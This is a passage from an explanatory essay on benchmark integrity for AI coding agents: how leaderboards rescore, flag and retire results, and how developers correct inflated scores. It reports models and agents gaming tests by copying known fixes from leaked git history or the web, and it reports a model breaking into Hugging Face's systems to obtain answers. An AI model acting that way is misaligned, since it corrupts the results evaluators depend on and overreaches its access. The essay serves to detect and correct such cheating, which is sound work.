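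| Second | How the grader judges the work, including closing a reward hack | Grade the old work again |
| Third | Documentation and other details that shouldn't affect scores | Keep the old results |

Under this convention, removing later git history from SWE-bench's images would require new runs, because it changes what the agent can access. Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 repairs would also have needed a new major version number.

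The second row can be too harsh on agents, because regrading doesn't give them another try with the shortcut closed. Maintainers should therefore label such scores "regraded" on the leaderboard and let submitters replace them with new runs.

Buchanan and colleagues recommend that each release also include a digest for every task, a short code computed from the task's files. If anyone changes a file, the code changes. An evaluator can then check which version of a task they have, even if somebody copied it without its version number.

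### Rescoring old entries

Maintainers can rescore an old entry only if they have a record of what the agent did. CAISI notes that people could assess the effect of SWE-bench's git history flaw after its discovery because the benchmark's repository keeps submitters' transcripts. Without the transcripts, someone would have had to rerun each agent, including any whose model or scaffold was no longer available.

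Maintainers can find shortcut passes from transcripts alone, but to rerun a corrected grader they also need the agent's finished work. A SWE-bench submission is a set of code changes, which is easy to store. Terminal-Bench's tests inspect the container the agent worked in, so regrading requires a saved copy of the container, or at least of the files the tests read.

If nobody published the transcripts, the maintainers can ask the submitter for them. If the submitter doesn't provide them, the maintainers can still calculate a range for what the agent would have scored without the shortcut. Suppose an agent passed 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%, and the shortcut was open on 15 tasks. At worst, the agent passed all 15 with the shortcut and could have solved none of them honestly, which leaves 385 passes, or 77%. If the maintainers have the result for each task and the agent passed only 12 of the 15,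 the lower limit rises to 77.6%. The leaderboard can show the range until somebody reruns the agent.

This doesn't help when the shortcut was available on every task, because the lower limit is then zero. In that case, maintainers should rerun the agent if they can and otherwise mark the score "not reviewed for this shortcut".

### Terminal-Bench's integrity policy

In 2026, after several incidents, Terminal-Bench's maintainers announced new rules for its 2.0 leaderboard. Submitters must provide a transcript of every passing attempt, and a judging model reads them all. The maintainers give zero for reward hacking and remove submissions for cheating. They decide case by case whether a removed organisation can resubmit. Submitters can challenge a finding, and the maintainers promised to release the judge so submitters can check their runs before uploading them.

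The right to challenge a flag matters because judging models raise many false alarms. But challenges correct only false alarms, since no submitter will challenge a pass that used a shortcut the judge missed. To catch missed shortcuts, the maintainers could have people read a sample of the attempts that the judge cleared. Releasing the judge also lets a dishonest submitter keep adjusting an agent until the judge stops flagging it.

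The announcement covered three agents, one of which had broken the rules twice.

| Agent | What happened | Submitter's explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, first case | OpenBlock changed the time limits | It didn't know this was cheating | Score withheld until OpenBlock resubmitted |
| OB-1, second case | OpenBlock stored solutions in the agent's program | None reported, but it apologised publicly | Submission removed |
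| Pilot | QuantFlow uploaded each task's test folder | The folders were left over by accident from its own testing code | Submission removed, with an invitation to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent copied solutions from the web into its notes | None reported | Affected attempts scored zero |

The first OB-1 case dates from September 2025. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when most tasks allowed five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The maintainers believed that OpenBlock acted in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote. They also clarified their documentation and wrote a checklist for approving submissions. OpenBlock quickly resubmitted with the correct limits and returned to first place, so it apparently hadn't needed the extra time.

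The second case was much more serious. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, describes an archived copy of OB-1's software that contained recorded solutions to 48 tasks, more than half of the benchmark. It also had a timer that delayed the end of a run to make its length plausible. Monk Z makes a competing agent and had a reason to present OB-1 unfavourably. Terminal-Bench confirms the stored solutions but doesn't mention the timer. If Monk Z's account is right, the timer is strong evidence that somebody meant to hide what the agent was doing.

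Monk Z found all this by unpacking the software, not by reading transcripts. Submitters provide the transcripts, and one willing to hide solutions might also edit the transcripts. Maintainers can guard against this by asking for a copy of the agent and running a few tasks themselves.

Terminal-Bench was right to remove both OB-1 and Pilot, because readers couldn't trust either score, whatever the motive. Any further penalty should depend on the company's conduct. Terminal-Bench invited QuantFlow to resubmit but reports no invitation to OpenBlock after the second case. That seems fair for a repeat violation that was much harder to explain as an accident. QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, but the submission would look the same if the upload had been deliberate. Transcripts could at least show whether the agent had opened the test files.

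A score of zero for ForgeCode's affected attempts also seems proportionate, since there is no public evidence that the company told its agent to look for solutions. But the agent's note-taking step could easily cause the same problem again. The maintainers could have required the company to change that step in order to stay on the leaderboard.

The policy would be fairer if it gave criteria for the case-by-case decisions, such as whether the submitter concealed the violation or had broken the rules before. It also doesn't specify who decides a challenge. Older benchmark organisations have more detailed rules on both.

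### How SPEC and MLCommons mark results

In February 2024, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose benchmarks measure the speed of computers, ruled against a version of Intel's compiler. The compiler made one test run faster with an optimization based on advance knowledge of that test's code and data.

SPEC kept the affected results and added a note to each one that explained the ruling and said the result would remain "for historical reference" (ServeTheHome, *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, 2024). It also stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation. The test was one of ten in the part of the suite that measures speed, so ServeTheHome expected the effect on overall scores to be fairly small. ServeTheHome first reported over 2,000 marked results, then over 2,500 in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on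 SPEC CPU2017 Example*, and Tom's Hardware reported more than 2,600.

SPEC's standard procedure for a published result that breaks the rules is stricter. Under its policies (SPEC, 2024), SPEC replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and gives the reasons in a header. The submitter can add an approved statement about how it has dealt with the problem, usually by pointing to a new result. If the submitter disputes the finding, the result can be reviewed again.

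An explanatory note suits a flaw that affected many submitters who probably acted in good faith. Computer makers such as Dell used a compiler that Intel supplied, much as SWE-bench's submitters used images that its maintainers supplied. But anyone who copies the score can omit the note. Replacing the score with "NC" prevents this, and is better for a case like OB-1's stored solutions. It is also more informative than deleting the entry, because a reader who remembers the old score can see what happened to it.

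MLCommons has detailed rules for MLPerf, its family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software. Submitters examine each other's entries before publication. If a review committee upholds an objection, the submitter has to fix the problem. If the committee then rejects the fix, it can ask the submitter to withdraw the entry or move it to an "open" division. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking.

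After publication, MLPerf's rules deal with violations whose correction would lower performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf group chairs screen the objection. If they don't reject it, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, whose report must include the submitter's response. Terminal-Bench could handle challenges similarly, but it shouldn't copy the 5% threshold, because 5% of an 80% score is four points, more than the gap between many leading agents.

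MLCommons also controls how companies advertise their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to label scores "unverified" if MLCommons hasn't reviewed them. A company has three business days to take down a claim that breaks the guidelines, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent non-compliant mark. MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, which gives it some power to enforce the guidelines.

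Most academic maintainers can correct only their own leaderboard. A banner on ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter*, for example, advertises first place with 81.8%, the score before the recalculation lowered it. Maintainers can ask a company to change such a claim, and they can give every corrected entry a permanent page for others to link to.

### Crediting the reporter

Maintainers depend on volunteers to look for flaws, and credit is the easiest way to encourage them. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 credits 28 people and six organisations for reporting problems, writing fixes or reviewing them. Naming the reporter beside each fix in the release notes would be even better, since a single list doesn't show who found what. Maintainers should ask first, because some reporters may prefer to stay anonymous, especially if the report affects their employer or a competitor.

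SPEC's graphics groups credit submitters who report their own mistakes. In SPEC's *Non-Compliant Results History*, an asterisk marks results that the submitter voluntarily declared non-compliant, including two from IBM in 2002.

### When to retire a benchmark

A shortcut is rarely reason enough to retire a benchmark, because maintainers can usually fix it. Retirement makes more sense when no practical repair would make the scores meaningful again. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) makes this argument about a benchmark that OpenAI helped create. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

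OpenAI's first reason was faulty tests. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details of one specific solution or checked for features the instructions never mentioned.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The real limit is less certain, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks and models may be able to pass some of the 82 honestly.

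The second reason was memorised answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI's most suggestive evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory.

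Maintainers could repair the tests, but they can't remove the answers from models that have already learned them. There is therefore a strong case for no longer using the benchmark to compare leading models, which is how OpenAI framed it. The benchmark may still be useful for other purposes, such as measuring progress in much weaker models. Its maintainers hadn't abandoned it either. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that they had just run the current generation of models.

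Retiring a benchmark also sends people to another one, which may be no better. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but Jain later reported that one model had retrieved the known fix in most of its passing runs on that benchmark. Maintainers would be wise to review some transcripts from a replacement before recommending it.

Maintainers can also retire individual tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight, including two whose solutions had become public and two that all the latest models solved every time. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but the average difficulty changes with every release, so scores from different releases aren't comparable.

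### What volunteers can afford

SPEC's procedures depend on resources that most academic groups don't have. Its members pay dues, and each organisation on the steering committee for its main group of benchmarks must contribute the equivalent of at least one full-time engineer. Computing costs can be high too. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion.

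Terminal-Bench pays for these runs with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. The grants make independent reruns possible, but some come from companies whose models are on the leaderboard. It helps that Terminal-Bench names its funders and that outsiders can inspect the data from the runs.

AI tools can reduce the work of checking reports. Buchanan and colleagues' auditing agents search a task for faults, run the reference solution and propose a repair, but only a person can accept it. The agents flagged 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repaired tasks (57.1% precision and 71.4% recall). These figures may be too favourable because the agents had helped to create that list. In a separate test on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, people confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags but also found faults that the agents had missed.

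Volunteers can do the most urgent steps without such tools or a computing budget. Acknowledging a report, posting a warning and marking old entries may take only a few hours. Volunteers can also ask submitters to supply transcripts and to pay for their own reruns, though small teams may need help with the cost. Maintainers who no longer have time for this can close the leaderboard to new entries and leave the data online with a list of known flaws, so others can take over the repairs.

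## What should authors do when their own score used the shortcut?

Maintainers can correct their leaderboard, but only the developer can correct the announcement, paper and model page where the same score usually appears. In 2026 two makers of coding models, Poolside and IQuestLab, had to deal with scores inflated by leaked git history. Poolside noticed the problem before publishing its score, but IQuestLab had already announced one.

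### How Poolside caught its inflated score

Staff at Poolside found that a training run of their Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% (apparently percentage points) on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams and colleagues suspected a shortcut because the model had not made a similar jump on other benchmarks. They soon found that it was copying fixes from later commits in the git history.

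They removed the history from their images and sent their fixes to Scale AI and Harbor. The flaw was already public, so they had no reason to keep it quiet. They also found the same flaw in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's images, although the published images didn't have it. In SWE-bench Multilingual, leftover version labels could still lead an agent to a task's solution.

Even with clean images, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, in web archives and in collections of software packages. If Poolside had published the first score it got after removing the history, that score might have been inflated too.

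Poolside was lucky that the jump was so large. Two extra points would have looked like ordinary progress, so developers need to read some transcripts even when a score seems plausible. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes a case found this way. The company tests coding agents on past changes to its own software. During a regular audit, one solution looked suspiciously close to the original change. The agent's log showed that it had found that change and copied it. Other agents had done the same.

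### What Poolside published

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over four runs on repaired images. This is about 15 points below the score Poolside discarded, but the difference doesn't measure the shortcut's effect, because the discarded score came from a version of the model that was still in training.

The repaired images couldn't stop an agent from finding a solution on the web, so Poolside had a judging model check all the evaluation runs for known shortcuts. People also reviewed runs. Poolside "did not find significant reward hacking", but a count would have been more useful, since readers can't tell whether it found no cases or a dozen.

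The comparison with other models is less careful. Poolside took their scores from published figures, mostly the developers' announcements, because it thought its own test setup might disadvantage them. But Poolside warns in the same report that the official versions of all four benchmarks were open to shortcuts. On SWE-Bench Pro, Laguna M.1 is 1.7 points behind Qwen3.5 and 3.4 behind DeepSeek-V4 Flash. If those models had access to the leaked history, Laguna M.1 may really be level with them or ahead.

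On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the bias could favour Poolside, which gave every task a three-hour limit and 32 processors and repaired some tasks that had been failing for unrelated reasons. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit found that longer time limits alone can raise scores considerably, so some of Laguna M.1's 4.8-point lead over GLM-4.7 may come from the extra time. Poolside describes these changes in the text and an appendix, but not in the results table. The table would have been clearer with the Laguna scores labelled "modified tasks and limits" and the others "published scores, not reviewed".

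When a shortcut turns up during training, the model itself may have learned to look for answers. Adams and colleagues call the affected version "particularly reward hack prone" and argue that developers can no longer reward a model only for passing. They suggest penalising shortcuts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists small penalties for malformed commands, failed tool calls and giving up too early, but none for copying a known fix. The final review is some evidence that the released models didn't keep looking for answers. A developer in this position should also say whether it made the released model by further training the affected version.

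### IQuest-Coder's correction

IQuestLab is the AI research division of Ubiquant, a hedge fund in Beijing. On 1 January 2026 it released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. This was a remarkable claim for such a small model. Claude Opus 4.5, the highest-scoring rival in IQuestLab's later technical report, scored 80.9%.

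IQuestLab had used images from before the SWE-bench maintainers' fix, so its model could read the later git history. Outsiders found the problem, and a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, credited the participants in a thread by the X user xeophon. IQuestLab had also published its transcripts, so outsiders could check what the model had done.

IQuestLab reran the benchmark in the official environment and got 76.2%. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review dated 4 January, gives both scores and the reason they differ. IQuestLab made the correction within three days, unless someone edited the review later.

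Accounts differ on how often the model used the history. Some say it did so in 24.4% of all its runs, while the BenchJack paper says it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. The 24.4% figure almost certainly refers to all runs, because 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks is exactly 122. The model's score of 81.4% means 407 correct answers, and no whole number out of 407 rounds to 24.4% (99 would be 24.3%, and 100 would be 24.6%).

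The number of runs that used the shortcut doesn't show how much it raised the score. If all 122 runs passed only because of the shortcut, the model's honest score would be 285 out of 500, or 57.0%. In the rerun, however, it solved 381 tasks, only 26 fewer than before. Some of the 122 runs may have failed anyway, or looked at the history without finding the answer, and the model could evidently solve many of the other tasks by itself. Subtracting 24.4 points from the original score would therefore have been very unfair to IQuestLab.

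### Where the old score survived

IQuestLab was quicker to correct its score than to explain the correction. The model's Hugging Face page, *IQuest Coder V1 40B Instruct*, shows the corrected score, 76.2%, and has a link near the top labelled "Clarification", but readers have to follow the link to learn what needed clarifying. On a copy of a related model's page, IQuestLab's link leads to a comment in a GitHub discussion. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (March 2026) gives the new score without mentioning the old one.

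The claim on the model page that IQuest-Coder achieves "leading results" on SWE-bench Verified also needed correcting, but it is still there. The original score of 81.4% would have put the model first in the report's comparison. With the corrected score of 76.2%, it is still ahead of the other open models listed there, but behind Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, by a tenth of a point, GPT-5.1. It would have been accurate to claim "leading results among open models".

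The corrected score is also easy to attach to the wrong model. The technical report lists 76.2% for a variant called Loop-Instruct and 70.4% for the ordinary 40B Instruct model. The ordinary model's Hugging Face page gives 76.2% as a result for the whole family, so someone downloading that model could easily overestimate its score by almost six points.

Scores on other people's pages are harder to correct. A May 2026 copy of SourcePulse's *IQuest-Coder-V1 by IQuestLab*, a third-party summary, still showed 81.4%. Critics can also spread an old score. In the introduction to a paper from the same month, Wang and colleagues use the 81.4% claim as an example of reward hacking but don't give the corrected score.

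### How to correct a published score

A developer who confirms that a score used a shortcut should mark it "under review" the same day, wherever it controls the page. The rerun may take a week, and people will go on quoting the score in the meantime. When the new result is ready, the developer should publish a dated notice with both scores side by side. For an imaginary model, it might read:

> Correction, 14 March: On 1 March we reported that Model A solved 400 of the 500 tasks in ExampleBench 1.2 (80.0%). The images we used contained a folder of reference solutions, and Model A copied from it in 60 of its successful runs. We removed the folder and ran all 500 tasks again. Model A solved 370 (74.0%), and this replaces our earlier score. Our claim that Model A is ahead of Model B no longer holds. A reader told us about the folder on 8 March. We link the transcripts of both runs below. We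 used the same images to test our smaller model and have not yet rechecked its score.

The notice keeps the old score so that someone who finds "80.0%" elsewhere can tell it is out of date. It also withdraws the claim about Model B, which people are more likely to remember than the number. The notice's last sentence is easy to leave out, but it matters because a developer that used faulty images once has probably used them for other models too.

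The next step is to update the places where people will look for the score:

- **The model page and announcement.** Both scores and the reason for the change should appear next to the result, or in a note directly below it. AiCybr's review did this in a short warning near the top, which was clearer than IQuestLab's own page.
- **The paper.** On arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers, authors can upload a corrected version while the earlier ones stay available. They should describe the change in the comments line on the paper's main page, because few readers compare versions.
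- **The leaderboard.** The developer should send the maintainers the new result and transcripts, and ask them to mark the old entry instead of deleting it.
- **People who repeated the score.** A web search for the model's name and the old number will find many of them. The developer should start with other papers' comparison tables and with sites that collect scores.

Copies of the model also need checking, because people who publish compressed versions often copy the original description, which may include the old score. The Hugging Face page for IQuest-Coder's 40B Instruct model lists 15 compressed versions. A developer can write to all 15 publishers in an afternoon.

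It also helps to keep a permanent description of the test conditions beside the score. On its SWE-bench Verified page, Epoch AI explains that it blocks network access and removes all git history from after the original bug report. If someone later finds another shortcut, readers can judge whether it could have affected Epoch AI's scores.

Conference papers can be harder to correct because conferences differ in what they allow after publication. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, accepts corrections and revised versions and keeps the original. If a conference has no way to submit corrections, authors can still post a corrected copy and link to it from their own site, but many readers will find only the original.

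Authors may also refuse to correct a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed work showing that earlier papers were wrong or misleading. This would give critics academic credit and put the dispute on the permanent record. The track would be too slow for a first warning, since peer review takes months and IQuestLab's whole correction took a few days. It would be more useful for a disputed score that other papers still cite.

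### When the model breaks into someone else's system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get a benchmark's answers. Correcting the score is the least urgent part of such a case, because another organisation's security has failed.

The developer should tell the owner of the system first, as soon as it suspects a break-in, even if it doesn't yet know whether the model gained anything on the benchmark. The owner may need to close the route the model used, replace passwords and find out whether the model reached anyone's private data. The developer can help by sending the relevant part of the transcript with exact times, so the owner can compare the transcript with the system's records.

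Authors should next tell the benchmark's maintainers about the shortcut. If the secret answers have leaked, the maintainers may have to write new questions. The developer's transcripts also contain those answers, so the developer needs to keep the transcripts out of its training data. Otherwise its next model could score well from memory, even if the original shortcut no longer works.

The developer should withdraw any score from the affected test. Adjusting the score would be difficult, because a model that has obtained the full set of answers could have used them on any task. A rerun without network access is a fair test only if the model has had no chance to learn the answers.

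The public account can leave out the break-in method and still be useful. Readers need to know which model and benchmark were involved, when the break-in happened, when each affected organisation heard about it, and whether any published score depended on it. Published accounts from both the model's developer and the owner of the affected system are valuable, because the developer can see what the model tried to do and the owner can see what it reached.

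### Does admitting an error damage trust?

Developers may worry that a correction will make people doubt their other results. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined a similar question for scientists who had retracted a paper, comparing citations to their earlier papers with citations to closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. This loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

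The result is encouraging, but it may not show that reporting an error yourself protects your reputation. Errors that scientists report themselves are probably more often honest mistakes than errors that others catch, and readers may be responding to that difference. Also, the study is about retracted papers, which are usually more serious than one wrong score in a long report.

Another reason for caution in applying the study to AI companies is that a scientist's reputation builds over years of citations, whereas much of the attention to a new model comes in its first few days. A company can gain customers or investors from an inflated score and lose little when it publishes a correction a month later. The study therefore gives companies a reason to report their errors, but it doesn't show that their incentives are strong enough to make them do so.

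IQuestLab's case falls between the study's two groups, because outsiders found the error but the company's published transcripts had made it possible to check. The reaction on Hacker News was mixed. One commenter saw the published transcripts as a reason to assume an honest oversight. Another agreed that it was probably an oversight, but thought it reflected badly on researchers who apparently hadn't looked at their model's output. Others joked about the company's name or dismissed open models as trained to do well on benchmarks. These comments are too few to measure the company's reputation, but they suggest that publishing transcripts earns some goodwill even when the transcripts reveal a mistake.

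The same flaw that embarrassed IQuestLab did much less harm to Poolside, because Poolside had no public claim to withdraw. Poolside could even present the discovery as evidence of careful work, in a kind of blog post that is well regarded. This is a good practical argument for reviewing transcripts before publication.

### When a competitor finds the shortcut

Competitors have a strong reason to examine each other's scores, and the problems they report are sometimes real. The maker of a competing agent reported that OB-1 contained stored solutions, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers confirmed it. Readers shouldn't dismiss a report because a competitor wrote it, but they do need to know about the competing interest.

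The declaration should be specific and appear near the beginning. For example, "I work for Company B, whose agent is second on this leaderboard" shows readers what the author stands to gain, while "The author works in the AI industry" is too vague. The author should also check their own company's agent by the same method and publish the result. Even an accurate report can give the false impression that the author's company is cleaner if it examines only rivals. Cursor avoided this by including its own model in its study.

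Poolside handled this fairly well when it wrote about other companies' models. Most of its examples came from its own agents. When it said that an agent running GPT-5.4 had searched for a solution online, it linked to the run and identified the relevant steps, so readers could check the claim without trusting Poolside. It also credited Kobe Chen and the Harbor team with the discovery.

Before publishing, a competitor should send the named developer the finding, the list of affected tasks and the transcript passages. It should ask questions the developer can answer, such as which images it used and whether the agent had internet access. Five working days is a reasonable time for a reply, although two may be justified if the score is already spreading quickly. A developer that needs longer can at least confirm that it is investigating, but it should not be able to veto publication.

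The IQuest-Coder discussion shows why it is worth asking. One Hacker News commenter suspected that IQuestLab had trained its model on the test data, and said clearly that this was unconfirmed. The cause was actually a set of old images. Either could explain an implausibly high score, but training on the test data would be a much more serious failure by the company. A competitor who published the guess as a finding would have done lasting damage, even if they had corrected it a few days later.

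The author should include the developer's reply in the report, or link to it if it is long. If the developer didn't reply, the author should state when they asked. If the developer disputes the finding, someone with no stake in either company should try to reproduce it. The maintainers are often the best people to ask. The author can publish the transcripts in the meantime, but should describe what the agent did and leave out the company's motives.
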